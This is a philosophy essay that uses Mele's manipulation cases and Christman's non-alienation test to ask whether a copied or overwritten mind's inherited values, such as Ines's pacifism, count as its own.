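# Whether a Copied Mind's Inherited Values Are Its Own: Historical Theories of Autonomy Applied to Copies

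## What it means for a mind to inherit values by copying

Personal autonomy is self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), to be autonomous is to act from desires, values and traits that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own. Some hold that it depends partly on how the person acquired it, so that a conviction reached by thinking differs from the same conviction planted by a hypnotist. Others consider only the person's present state of mind. Both camps developed their views mainly for human beings, who acquire their values slowly. A copied mind begins with the psychology of an earlier mind, its original, including convictions that took the original years to form. The copy and the original may or may not be the same person.

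Everyone in this debate accepts that our values all trace back to influences. Christman (1991) grants that no one is "a fully formed and intact 'will' blossoming out of nowhere" in *Autonomy and Personal History*, an early statement of the historical approach. He tries to say when values that come from influences still deserve to count as ours. A copy does arrive all at once with a fully formed will, but that will comes from the life of a particular person.

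Copying here means carrying over a whole psychology, including beliefs, desires, intentions, character and apparent memories. The memories are "apparent" because the copy seems to remember doing things that she never did if she is a different person from the original. Chatbots that imitate a person's style, the starting point of *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025), are not copies in this sense.

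### Ines, Omar and three cases

Ines is a doctor who became a pacifist over twenty years. She treated people injured in war, read the standard defences of just war, argued with colleagues who believed them, conceded some points but not others, and came to believe that killing in war is always wrong.

In case A, a laboratory records Ines's psychology and creates a new mind from the recording. This fresh copy wakes as a pacifist, with what seem to be memories of two decades of argument. In case B, the laboratory erases the values of Omar, an existing person, while he sleeps and without asking him, and replaces them with Ines's. Omar, now an overwritten agent, keeps his body and his memories, which are now memories of a life he lived on other principles. Case C is like case A, except that the laboratory replaces the pacifism in the recording with militarism, an admiration for war as an instrument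 of policy, before creating the new mind. Apart from militarism and whatever depends on it, this edited copy has everything that Ines has.

Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) restates the thin sense of "value" that much of the literature relies on, in which a person values something when she is both motivated towards it and believes it to be good. Mele, whose stories about manipulation have shaped the debate, offers this to clarify his meaning and not as a theory of value. This sense is enough here because the motivation and the belief are both psychological states of the sort that copying would carry over. The term "pro-attitude" is broader and covers any state that inclines someone towards something, including desires and preferences that the person does not think good.

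The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the usual conditions on autonomy into competency conditions, which concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires and values one acts on are truly one's own. The fresh copy reasons and controls herself as well as Ines does, so if Ines is competent, any doubt about the copy's autonomy has to be about authenticity. That doubt can be limited to particular values, because people can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs the rest of his life well. This distinction matters in Case C, where the problem, if there is one, concerns the copy's militarism and perhaps not her love of medicine.

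### Theories that look back and theories that do not

The usual argument for considering a person's past starts from a pair of psychological twins, two people with exactly similar minds, one of whom developed hers by growing up and the other through a neurologist's implant. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, holds that only the twin who grew up possesses her attitudes autonomously, and that nothing in the present could mark the difference, since the two minds match. Historical theories hold that how a person acquired an attitude bears on her autonomy or responsibility, while structural theories hold that only her present psychology matters. Writers also call the historical view "externalism" or "historicism" and the structural view "internalism."

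Mele defines an agent's internal condition at a time as everything true of her psychology then, except facts about how it came to be that way. On his account, externalism about responsibility is true if an agent who is responsible for what she does could have been in the same internal condition and done the same thing, yet not been responsible, only because she came to be in that condition differently. Ines and her new copy nearly fit this test. When the copy wakes, it is in the internal condition Ines was in when she was recorded, so a structural theorist must give both the same verdict. A historical theorist may judge them differently but doesn't have to.

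How he separates them depends on the kind of historical condition he accepts. A positive condition requires the agent to have a certain sort of past, while a negative condition requires her not to have a certain sort, such as one that includes a night like Omar's. The difference matters little for ordinary adults, who all have pasts, but it matters in case A. Mele points out that any positive condition on responsibility implies that no possible agent is responsible for its first action, whereas a negative condition does not. Applied to values, a positive condition would mean that the fresh copy's pacifism is not her own when she wakes, unless Ines's past counts as hers. A negative condition would let it be her own, unless her creation itself counts as the wrong sort of past. Omar fails the negative condition because he has the kind of past it rules out.

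Some definitions can be read either as requiring a good history or as ruling out a bad one. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, by Insoo Hyun, defines authentic values as ones with a causal history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint. On the first reading, a new copy must have such a history. On the second, it is enough that nothing improper happened. The copy's pacifism does have a causal history, which runs back through a recording device to a hospital and a great deal of argument, but the definition doesn't settle whether the part before the recording belongs to the copy.

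### Where the copy's values might come from

One answer is that whether the copy's values are her own depends only on her own history. She has no history when she wakes, so her pacifism is at best a starting point. After ten years of living by it, defending it and sometimes doubting it, she may have made it hers. A rival answer counts Ines's twenty years as part of the copy's history, because the copy received the reasons for pacifism and the habits of mind that Ines used to weigh them, along with the conclusion. How good this answer is depends partly on personal identity. Mele imagines beings that receive a copy of an actual person's psychological profile, and asks whether such a being and its source are two persons, as he believes, or one person in two places. If Ines and her copy were one person, Ines's twenty years would already be the copy's own history.

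Copying also looks something like manipulation, because the laboratory settled what the copy would value before she could object. The paradigm threats to autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, are brainwashing and addiction, and copying is neither. As in brainwashing, someone else's act put the values there, but the copy had no earlier judgement for that act to bypass.

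All three conflict with the claim that the origin of a person's values doesn't matter. Harry Frankfurt defended this claim for moral responsibility, arguing that if a person wholeheartedly identifies with desires that fit the rest of her mind, how she came to have them "makes no difference".

These answers diverge across the three cases. It is natural to describe Omar as manipulated, because he had values and lost them. In case C, the appeal to the original's history fails for militarism, the value for which the copy most needs it, because Ines's twenty years led her away from militarism. Case A is the hardest because the fresh copy has the same pacifism as Ines, for the same reasons, and nobody lost anything when the copy acquired it.

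### Developing a value, possessing it and acting on it

Asking whether the copy's pacifism is autonomous combines several questions. Mele (1993), replying to Christman in *History and Personal Autonomy*, distinguished whether a person autonomously developed a value, whether she autonomously possesses it now, and whether she is autonomous with respect to its influence on what she does.

His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the condition from within. Once addicted, she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she ought to get rid of the desire, but she cannot. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. A copy may be in the opposite position, possessing a value autonomously without having developed it.

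In an ordinary life, asking whether a value developed autonomously is the same as asking whether its holder developed it autonomously. For the fresh copy these are different questions, because it was Ines who autonomously developed its pacifism. If a theory requires only that the value have a respectable origin, the copy passes, but so, awkwardly, does Omar, whose new pacifism has the same origin. If the theory requires that the holder developed the value, both fail. The edited copy's militarism fails either way, because nobody reasoned their way to it, unless the laboratory copied it from a thoughtful militarist's recording.

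The copy does much better on possession, which depends on present control. Weimer argues that a person keeps a value autonomously only if she is disposed and able to review it rationally when unexpected evidence calls for that, and able to shed it if the review goes against it. She need not be able to drop it at will. Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other, may have been entirely autonomous, so long as he would have listened to good evidence that his scriptures were forgeries. The fresh copy has whatever abilities of this sort Ines has. But Weimer presents this condition as necessary, not sufficient, and he notes that a brainwashed agent might well meet it. Omar, for example, could be as open to argument about his new pacifism as Ines is about hers. So for a historical theorist, meeting the condition is not enough to show that the copy's values are its own.

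Weimer also remarks that someone can dismiss an argument without a second thought and remain autonomous, if she considered that argument when she formed the value. If the argument is new to her, the same dismissal may show a rigidity that autonomy does not allow. This matters more for copies than for the people he had in mind. Suppose a visitor gives the fresh copy a defence of humanitarian war that Ines weighed and rejected years ago. The copy seems to remember rejecting it. If Ines's weighing counts as the copy's own, she can dismiss the argument again without further thought. If it does not, she is a pacifist who has never considered the argument, however familiar it feels, and perhaps she ought to hear the visitor out. One could reply that she only needs to have the relevant considerations in her head now, whoever put them there. That seems right to a point, but it makes who did the thinking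 less important than a strict historical theorist would like.

Autonomy with respect to action depends on different facts. Weimer takes from Mele the case of a soldier whose wounds have left him totally paralysed and unable to communicate, but who still thinks clearly about how he ought to live. Weimer judges that the man has lost a large part of his autonomy. Christman counts only the ability to form intentions, so someone whom circumstances prevent from carrying them out has lost freedom but not autonomy. If the laboratory runs the fresh copy on a machine with no way to speak or move, then on Weimer's view she lacks a kind of autonomy that Ines has, for reasons unrelated to where her values came from. If she is given a body and a job, she can act on her pacifism that same afternoon, for example by refusing a post with an arms manufacturer, although she developed none of it. Weimer does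 not even require that such actions succeed.

### Autonomy and moral responsibility

Much of the literature on manipulated and newly created agents concerns moral responsibility, roughly whether someone is a fitting target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, rather than autonomy. Frankfurt's claim that origins make no difference and the conclusions of Mele's 2025 paper are both about responsibility, so they cannot simply be restated as claims about autonomy. Fischer (2010), in *Responsibility and Autonomy*, describes parallel literatures on the two topics, with similar analyses and objections but puzzlingly little contact. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, complains that philosophers too often take the relevance of one topic to the other for granted.

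Arpaly's evidence includes a case from the philosopher David Velleman. A man meets an old friend to settle a small difference, finds himself shouting, and later realises that grievances he had never examined had taken over. Velleman does not count the shouting as a fully autonomous action, yet most of us would blame the man for it. So people can be responsible for actions they do not perform autonomously. *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy* (2002), by Marina Oshana, attributes part of the confusion between the two to a failure to distinguish acting autonomously on one occasion, which is closely tied to responsibility for that act, from being an autonomous agent overall.

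Whether a conclusion about responsibility also applies to autonomy depends on how the two are related, and specialists disagree about that. Fischer holds that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient, because autonomy also requires something like guidance by one's own voice. If he is right, an argument that Omar is not responsible for acting on his implanted values is also an argument that he does not act on them autonomously. But an argument that the fresh copy *is* responsible for her first refusal leaves open whether she refused autonomously. In his chapter *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency* (2005), Michael McKenna argues that neither is necessary for the other, because autonomy requires more control than responsibility but less knowledge. On his view, an agent who escapes blame because she lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires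 may still be perfectly autonomous, so we cannot always infer a lack of autonomy from a lack of responsibility, as Fischer would allow.

On both views, an agent who is not responsible because she lacks enough control is not autonomous either, since autonomy requires at least that much control and probably more. Most arguments about manipulation have this form, or are meant to. Their conclusions carry over to autonomy when the agent is not responsible because of how she got the value, but not when the reason is ignorance or a threat at the moment of acting. Showing that an agent is responsible does not establish that she is autonomous, so even if a newly made mind can deserve blame for what it does on its first morning, a defender of the fresh copy's autonomy would still have to show that its values are its own.

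## Mele's manipulation cases and what they imply for a copy

### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes Ann and Beth, two equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth works less because she cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has tested and refined over the years, and she is sure that long days in the office would ruin the life she likes. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, and when persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive and brainwashers to make Beth the same. The psychologists conclude that the cause is Ann's unusual ranking of values. The brainwashers install that ranking in Beth and remove whatever competes with it, making her what Mele calls Ann's "psychological twin."

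Beth notices the change and guesses that her old life had gone stale without her realising. When she reviews her new values, she finds that they support the way she now lives, and she endorses them wholeheartedly, as Ann would. More reflection would not help her because, as Weimer explains, the new values are so central to her identity that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom evaluates them by any other standard. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in her devotion to work and that Beth, to a large extent, is not. He attributes the difference to their histories.

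Beth's new values are copies of Ann's. If Mele is right about her, having an exact copy of Ann's value doesn't make it Beth's own, however well Ann acquired it. It doesn't follow that a copied value can never belong to its recipient. The dean both destroyed values that Beth had worked out for herself and gave her somebody else's, so our reaction to her story doesn't show which of these took away her autonomy. A laboratory that made a fresh copy of Ann would give a mind somebody else's values without destroying any.

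### When an attitude counts as compelled

Mele's 1995 explanation of what went wrong concerns the possession of an attitude. To possess a value autonomously a person must possess it authentically, and she does not possess it authentically if she is compelled to have it. "Compelled" is a technical term here. Mele marks it with an asterisk, which De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, leaves off. Weimer and Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, word the account differently, but it comes to this. A person's pro-attitude is compelled if:

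1. she came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life;
2. as a result of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed it;
3. she did not arrange the bypassing herself; and
4. she neither has nor used to have other pro-attitudes that would support her identifying with it, leaving aside any that are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she did not ask for.

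The relevant capacities include the ability to assess and revise one's values rationally and to identify with a value after informed reflection. The dean's attempts at persuasion engaged Beth's capacities, but the brainwashing bypassed them.

Being practically unable to shed a value is fairly ordinary. Mele describes a father so devoted to his children that he cannot uproot his concern for them. He would have a decisive reason to try if the CIA convinced him that it would destroy his children's lives unless he stopped caring, and would see them flourish if he did. But he can't bring about such conditions, and they won't arise on their own, so he can't shed his devotion. No one would call it foreign to him for that reason. Mele therefore needs both clauses, since an attitude is compelled only if the person is practically unable to shed it and that inability results from bypassing.

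The remaining two clauses are exceptions. A woman who pays brainwashers to make her industrious has chosen to have her own judgement bypassed, and Mele does not treat the result as compelled. He also does not treat a new attitude as compelled when it fits something the person already cared about. If Beth had always wished that she could put philosophy first, that wish would support her new devotion. Merely having liked philosophy would not, because the brainwashers installed a readiness to put it above everything else. The proviso about unsheddable products of bypassing prevents manipulators from meeting this exception by implanting supporting attitudes along with the one they want. Beth's new values support one another, but this does not exempt them, because they were all implanted together.

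### Whether Beth could have done otherwise

Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* reports that Mele's exchanges with Michael McKenna about these cases "have not quite clicked," and that Mele partly blames his own terminology. In one misunderstanding, McKenna assumed that Beth, although stuck with her new values, could still act against them on a particular day, for example by leaving an article unfinished to go to her sister's wedding. Mele meant that neither Beth nor Ann could.

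What the case proves depends on whether Ann and Beth can do anything but work. Many structural theorists hold that a person acts freely only if she has certain abilities when she acts, such as the ability to do otherwise. They can also accept that people are sometimes responsible for what they could not help at the time, because of something they did earlier. In Cyr's example, a driver too drunk to realise that he is impaired is responsible for killing a pedestrian because he was responsible for getting drunk. Similarly, if Ann cannot do anything but work, her freedom in working may derive from earlier choices by which she made herself into that sort of person. Beth made no such choices. A structural theorist could therefore agree that the two women differ without giving up his view, since on that view neither now has the abilities that directly free action requires, and only Ann exercised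 them earlier.

That reply is not available if both women can stay away from the office. They then have the same values and abilities, so a theory that considers only the present has to treat them alike. McKenna therefore prefers to read the story this way. He grants that this reading strongly supports the historical view, though he also thinks that a defender of Beth's responsibility has a response.

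### Sally and Chuck

Mele's *Manipulated Agents* (2019) uses a more violent pair. Chuck enjoys killing people and has no reservations about it. When he was younger he tortured animals, but he sometimes felt guilty or squeamish and occasionally thought of stopping. He decided to get rid of these feelings and performed cruel acts more and more often until he was incapable of mercy. Sally came to see herself as petty, self-centred and somewhat cruel when she was a teenager. She worked on her character until she was one of the kindest people alive and seriously injuring anybody was not an option for her.

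One night a team of psychologists erases Sally's values and puts Chuck's in their place. They leave her memory intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill George, a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. She thinks about it. Killing him fits everything she now values, and morality strikes her as a system for weaklings. She kills him that afternoon, and while she sleeps the psychologists put her back as she was. (In a 2016 version of the story Mele calls this woman Beth, too.)

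Mele judges that Chuck is responsible for his murders and that Sally is not responsible for hers. Most of the non-philosophers who read the stories for an appendix to the book agreed, according to Testa's (2021) review, *Manipulated Agents*. Mele's explanation, which he calls the radical reversal suggestion, is that Sally's old character ruled out killing George, she was to a significant extent responsible for having that character, and she killed him only because others had replaced it. He applies the same reasoning to good values. In a companion story, Chuck wakes with a saint's values, helps to build a house for charity and buys about fifty boxes of Girl Scout cookies for a homeless shelter, and Mele gives him no moral credit. On this view, the goodness of an implanted value doesn't earn a person credit for acting on it, which matters for Omar, whose new pacifism many readers will admire.

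In another version, Chuck has not fully hardened his heart, so he can still show mercy and moral reasons still have a faint hold on him. The psychologists give Sally these values, so she could spare George, but she kills him anyway. Mele still does not hold her responsible, because her ability to spare him comes entirely from what the psychologists implanted. He would judge differently if some of her old kindness had survived and given her the power to resist. This version resolves the problem raised by the dispute about Beth, since Sally now has whatever abilities Chuck has, but only for readers who share Mele's reaction. Testa finds it hard to see why we should trust intuitions about situations so unlike any that occur, and is not satisfied by Mele's reply that such situations are legitimate when the question is conceptual. Anyone studying copied minds has to consider remote cases, but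 that is no reason to trust our reactions to them more than Testa does.

### The 2019 condition

Mele condensed these judgements into a condition that he labels NFMR. As Mele restates it in his 2025 paper, an agent does not freely perform an action, and is not morally responsible for it, if all four of these things are true:

1. for years, until manipulators intervened, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do that kind of thing;
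2. he was morally responsible for having long-standing values of that sort;
3. very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the action attracts him; and
4. because of the change, either he can refrain but owes that ability only to implanted values radically unlike his old ones, or his new values leave him with at least a "Luther-style" inability to refrain.

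The phrase comes from Daniel Dennett's discussion of Luther's "I can do no other." In this sense, a person whose reason is in good order cannot act otherwise because he sees so clearly what the situation requires. The two halves of the last clause together cover the reading on which Beth could have gone to the wedding and the reading on which she could not. The condition no longer mentions unsheddable values, which Cyr connects with the confusion between Mele and McKenna.

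The 1995 account and NFMR also answer different questions. De Marco stresses that the earlier account is about possessing an attitude autonomously and the later one is about being responsible for an action, and that someone compelled to have an attitude can still be responsible for acting on it. In Mele's example of milder manipulation, Carl has promised himself not to snack for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an extra urge to snack about once a day. Carl can always resist the urge, but he gives in about one time in twenty, and he is responsible for those snacks. People acquire many attitudes without much judgement, and if every such influence cancelled responsibility, they would be responsible for little. This is why NFMR applies only when a person's values have changed both radically and suddenly.

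Mele's verdicts do not depend on there being a manipulator. According to Mele, an electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle that reversed someone's values would affect her autonomy in the same way as a team of brainwashers, so De Marco replaces "manipulation" with "bypassing" in the condition. If a fault in the laboratory's equipment had put Ines's values into Omar while he slept, Mele's verdict on Omar would be the same.

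### Omar

Whether Omar meets these conditions depends on what he was like before. Suppose he was an army officer who had thought hard about soldiering and, over many years, had made himself into a man for whom leaving the army in protest against war was unthinkable. The laboratory overwrites him during the night, and the next morning he resigns on pacifist grounds. His old values, which he was responsible for having, ruled out even wanting to do this. He did not consent to the change, and any ability he has to stay in the army comes from Ines's values, not his own. He meets all four parts of NFMR, so he is not responsible for resigning. Since this is because of how he got the value, not because of ignorance or a threat, his resignation is not autonomous either.

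Omar's pacifism meets three of the 1995 account's conditions for being compelled. His capacities were bypassed because he was asleep, he arranged none of it, and his former values would have led him to reject pacifism. The remaining condition is that he be practically unable to shed it, and whether he is depends on Ines. If her pacifism was so settled that she could not have given it up, Omar receives that inability along with the value. If she could have given it up with a year's effort, presumably so could he, and then his pacifism is not compelled, although the laboratory overwrote him just as thoroughly.

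That result is hard to defend by saying that Omar's pacifism is up to him to the extent that he can get rid of it. He would have to want to get rid of it, and he now judges everything by Ines's standards, which approve of it. The 2019 condition handles this better, because under it an ability to refrain that rests wholly on implanted values does not make him responsible. So some versions of Omar are not responsible for acting on their pacifism the next morning, even though it is not compelled.

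He might have escaped both if he had been a reluctant soldier who had always hated bloodshed. He would then have had an attitude of his own that supported pacifism, and he might well have come to want to resign without anyone's help. After ten years the manipulation is no longer very recent, so NFMR no longer applies to what he does, but his pacifism remains compelled on the 1995 account for as long as he cannot shed it.

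### The fresh copy

Assume for now that the fresh copy is a new agent and that Ines's twenty years are not part of the copy's past. Then she meets none of NFMR's conditions. She has had no long-standing values, let alone ones that ruled out her present behaviour, and nobody transformed her, because she did not exist before she woke. Mele says the same of an imagined being that comes into existence with the psychology of a kind little boy. So NFMR does not rule out the copy's being responsible when she refuses the arms manufacturer's job on her first day.

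The 1995 account is less clear about the copy. On the natural reading, a capacity must exist before someone can bypass it, and the copy had no judgement before the laboratory created her. But Killmister reports that Mele also counts undeveloped capacities as bypassed, as in very young children. His example is a child whose parents use vivid pictures of the hell awaiting doubters to instil religious belief so firmly that she can never shake it off. If undeveloped capacities count, perhaps non-existent ones do too. Killmister also describes bypassing as acquiring an attitude through an external force rather than by exercising one's critical skills, which fits the copy very well. On this broad reading, the copy's pacifism is compelled, provided that she cannot shed it and nothing suitable among her other attitudes supports it.

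There are good reasons to prefer the narrow reading. The indoctrinated child already exists, and her parents could have waited until she was able to judge for herself, whereas the copy could never have judged anything without being created with a psychology. Killmister's main objection to Mele, which concerns his treatment of upbringing, also makes the broad reading harder to defend. Children learn to respect evidence and reasons before they can assess anything. They cannot later shed that respect, and any endorsement they give it as adults already relies on it. By Mele's clauses, then, the attitudes that make self-control possible look compelled in nearly everyone. A critic who uses the broad reading against the copy has to explain why it does not also count against Ines.

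In 1995, Mele thought that Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence as a fully formed adult, could possess her values autonomously from the start, but he stipulated that she could shed any of them. Mele's remarks therefore do not settle what he should say about a new mind with values it cannot shed.

The dispute about Beth's abilities also bears on the copy. Suppose that Ines could no more have accepted the arms manufacturer's offer than Luther could have recanted. She may still be responsible for refusing it, because she spent twenty years making herself into someone who would. If the copy is a new agent, she has no such history, so a structural theorist who requires the ability to do otherwise could credit Ines with her refusal and deny the copy credit for the same refusal, without objecting to how the copy came to exist. If Ines could have accepted the offer, so could the copy,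 and the copy could be responsible for refusing without having made any earlier choice. On this view, firm convictions can count against a new agent, because she has made no earlier choices that could make her responsible when her values leave her no alternative.

### The edited copy

In case C, the laboratory replaced Ines's pacifism with militarism in a recording, not in a person. Ines is still a pacifist, and the copy never was one, so no part of NFMR applies to the copy either.

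Many people will find this surprising, and a variation on Sally's story shows why. Suppose the psychologists leave Sally alone but record her psychology, replace her values in the recording with Chuck's, and make a new woman from it. The new woman wakes with apparent memories of struggling to become kind, is surprised by a desire to kill George, thinks it over and kills him. Her internal condition is the same as Sally's in the original story. NFMR excuses Sally but not the new woman, even though the same people made the same substitution for the same purpose.

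A historical theorist can accept this. He already holds that psychological twins may differ in responsibility, and only Sally lost a character she had built, since the new woman had no earlier one. But if the new woman's case disturbs us because somebody chose her values in order to produce a killing, NFMR does not capture that concern, since it applies only to people who have lost their earlier values.

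The 1995 account can distinguish the edited copy from the fresh one, though only on the broad reading of bypassing. The fresh copy probably got from Ines some attitudes that support pacifism and that she could shed if she tried, such as a liking for certain writers or a distrust of generals. Mele disregards supporting attitudes only when they are unsheddable products of bypassing, so these would count, and her pacifism would not be compelled. The edited copy has the same attitudes, but they count against militarism. Her militarism is therefore compelled if she cannot shed it, unless the laboratory changed enough of her other attitudes to support it. Many people want this result, but the broad reading also raises the difficulty about childhood.

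### Conditions that are only ways to fail

Both of Mele's accounts describe ways a person can fail to possess an attitude autonomously. Weimer points out that the 1995 clauses identify one such way and leave room for others. Alice, the self-made heroin addict, is an example of another. No one bypassed her judgement, so her craving is not compelled, yet she does not possess it autonomously.

NFMR has gaps too, as Mele shows with the case of Mike, a badly behaved small child. Manipulators replace Mike's values overnight with those of a nice child, and the next day he is kind to a playmate. NFMR doesn't cover Mike, because small children don't have long-standing values for which they are responsible. Mele is still strongly disinclined to hold him responsible for the kindness. The manipulators implanted the values without Mike's consent, the values were very unlike his old ones, and without the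 manipulation he would have had no chance of acting as he did. Some of this is true of the edited copy. Other people chose her militarism without her consent, and if they had left the recording alone, she would have woken as a pacifist. But Mike had values of his own to lose, even if he had done little to shape them, and Mele says he leans neither way about a new being in Mike's position.

A positive verdict requires sufficient conditions for autonomy, and Mele offered some in 1995. Das (2018), in *A Critique of Alfred R Mele's Work on Autonomous Agents*, lists three: the agent has no compelled or coercively produced motivations, her beliefs are conducive to informed deliberation about all the matters that concern her, and she deliberates reliably. Mele presents them as jointly sufficient for psychological autonomy if autonomy is compatible with determinism, but he doesn't claim they are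 necessary.

On the narrow reading of bypassing, the fresh copy has no compelled motivations unless Ines did, and she deliberates as reliably as Ines. Her beliefs are more of a problem, because if she is a new agent and no one has told her so, she wrongly believes that she treated the wounded and argued with colleagues for twenty years, and she will rely on those beliefs in deciding how far to trust her convictions. The laboratory could correct most of this by telling her what she is. She would then seem to meet all three conditions on her first day. Mele has not been willing to say as much about the first decisions of minutelings, his imaginary beings with copied psychologies.

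The edited copy is worse off in this respect. She has apparent memories of arguing her way to pacifism, yet she admires war. Beth explained her own change by supposing that her old life had gone stale, and the edited copy will probably find some equally plausible story, perhaps that she grew out of her squeamishness. As long as she believes it, she is badly informed about why she holds the value she is about to act on. If the laboratory told her that it had written the militarism into her, she could still draw on most of Ines's objections to war.

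## Christman's test: would the copy accept how its values arose?

Under Mele's accounts, what the manipulated person thinks of her new values hardly matters. Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, endorses hers wholeheartedly, and Mele still denies that they are hers. Christman gives the person's response much more weight. Roughly, he thinks a value is hers if she accepts it, or would accept it, knowing how she came by it. He has defended two versions of this idea, and only the later one lets a laboratory test a copy by telling it where its values came from and seeing how it reacts.

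### The 1991 test

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin had proposed that a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, she identifies with it, which means roughly that she wants to be moved by it. Christman worried that someone could manufacture the approval along with the desire. Requiring the desire to fit the rest of her character or a plan for her whole life doesn't solve this problem. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, he points out that brainwashers could condition a person so severely that she goes on building her life along the lines they set, so an entire life can be "coherently" manipulated.

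He therefore looked at how the desire developed, using "desire" broadly enough to cover values. In the wording that Mele quotes, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about (or would not have) under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
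3. the reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The rationality requirement is weak. Christman mainly wants to exclude obvious inconsistencies among a person's beliefs and desires.

Ines passes easily. Her pacifism developed through argument, so she almost certainly noticed it happening, and she did not resist. Omar was asleep and noticed nothing, but if he was the career officer for whom leaving the army was unthinkable, he fails, because he would have fought the laboratory had he known what it was doing. Even a reluctant soldier who hated bloodshed might fail, since he could welcome pacifism and still resist having strangers give it to him overnight.

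The test is harder to apply to the fresh copy, who did not exist while her pacifism developed and so could neither attend to the process nor resist it. We could imagine her, with her present mind, watching Ines argue with colleagues. She would not object, but this tells us little because she already agrees with the conclusion. Beth, as she now is, would likewise approve of her brainwashers. The person whose resistance matters must be one who had not yet acquired the value, and the copy has had it for as long as she has existed.

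Or we could imagine that the laboratory wakes Ines before adding the pacifism and tells her what it is about to do. She presumably has firm views about how people should come by their convictions, and she might well refuse. But if the laboratory went ahead, it would be altering an existing mind against its will, as it did with Omar. So her refusal is no evidence about a copy who wakes with her pacifism already in place.

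The edited copy presents the same difficulty. Ines would have resisted having her pacifism replaced with militarism. If her response counted for the copies, the 1991 test would give the result many readers would like, with the fresh copy passing and the edited copy failing. But her response counts for them only if her past is also theirs. If it isn't, the test gives no clear result for either copy.

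Any verdict under the test would also be permanent. Weimer notes that on the original theory, a desire that developed in the right way remains autonomous for as long as it exists. By the same reasoning, a desire that developed in the wrong way can never become autonomous, because later reflection cannot change how it developed. An ordinary person acquires values at different times and in different ways, so each can get its own verdict. The copy received all her starting values together, so if copying was a faulty way to acquire them, that would count against all of them permanently.

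### Why Christman changed the test

Mele used the example of a self-made heroin addict to argue that a good history is not enough. Schnieder (2012) reports in *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption* that Christman accepted Mele's criticism that a desire's history should not be judged apart from the person's present attitude to it. A bad history does not necessarily disqualify a desire either. Someone can reject the strict religious upbringing that led to her faith and still not feel that the faith is foreign to her.

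In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman argues that what matters is a person's attitude to a trait in light of its origin, not her opinion of the origin itself. He might think his own upbringing too restrictive, for example, and still accept how he turned out. He contrasts this with a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary politics only because people kidnapped and tortured her during a period she had blotted from memory. If she would disavow the devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

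He also dropped the idea of identification, which he thought ambiguous. In one sense, a person identifies with a trait just by admitting that she has it, as an addict might, and that is too little for autonomy. In another, she must endorse it wholeheartedly, which most people cannot do for many of their traits. Christman replaced identification with non-alienation. In his sense, a person is alienated from a trait if she judges against it, feels constricted by it as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. Someone who is merely undecided or ambivalent about a trait is not alienated from it.

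The core of the new test appears in a 2007 article, *Autonomy, History, and the Subject of Justice*, and the full version in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reproduces the later conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to one of her basic values or commitments if:

1. she is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of it;
2. she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
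3. were she to reflect on it critically, in a sustained way and over a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it, she would not be alienated from it, which means that she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable autobiographical narrative organised by her "diachronic practical identity"; and
4. nothing that distorts reflection constrains this imagined reflection.

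(Christman divides the third condition into two.) The reflection may be purely hypothetical, and he does not expect anyone to step outside her whole character to do it. She considers one trait at a time and judges it with the rest of her mind. The fresh copy is as competent and reflective as Ines, so the test depends on how the copy would react to the history of its pacifism.

### Which history the copy should reflect on

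When the copy wakes, she believes Ines's history is her own. If she is a new agent, she is mistaken, and the laboratory's records show it. Christman requires a person's conception of how she acquired a value to be only "minimally adequate," which he explains as consistent with accepted evidence and known causal consequences. Schnieder takes this to mean that someone whose account of how she acquired a value openly contradicts the known facts lacks a degree of self-knowledge that autonomy requires. If so, the copy's pacifism is not autonomous until somebody corrects her, even if she would take the news calmly. On a more lenient reading, it is enough that she would accept the value if she had an adequate description of how she acquired it.

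Schnieder adds that people forget early childhood and repress unpleasant memories, so a person can rule out serious mistakes about her own past only by talking to others. The copy needs others even more, because her memories are just like Ines's and she could search them for years without finding out that she was a copy.

So someone has to decide what to tell the copy. Suppose they describe only Ines's twenty years. The copy recognises the hospital and the arguments, and feels as much at home with her pacifism as Ines does. But this description leaves out the event that put the pacifism into her, and it would fit Omar equally well, since his pacifism also grew out of those twenty years. If he reflected on Ines's argument and heard nothing about the night in the laboratory, he would probably accept the value too. A description that leaves out the overwriting cannot be adequate for Omar, and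 it is difficult to see why one that leaves out the copying should be adequate for the copy.

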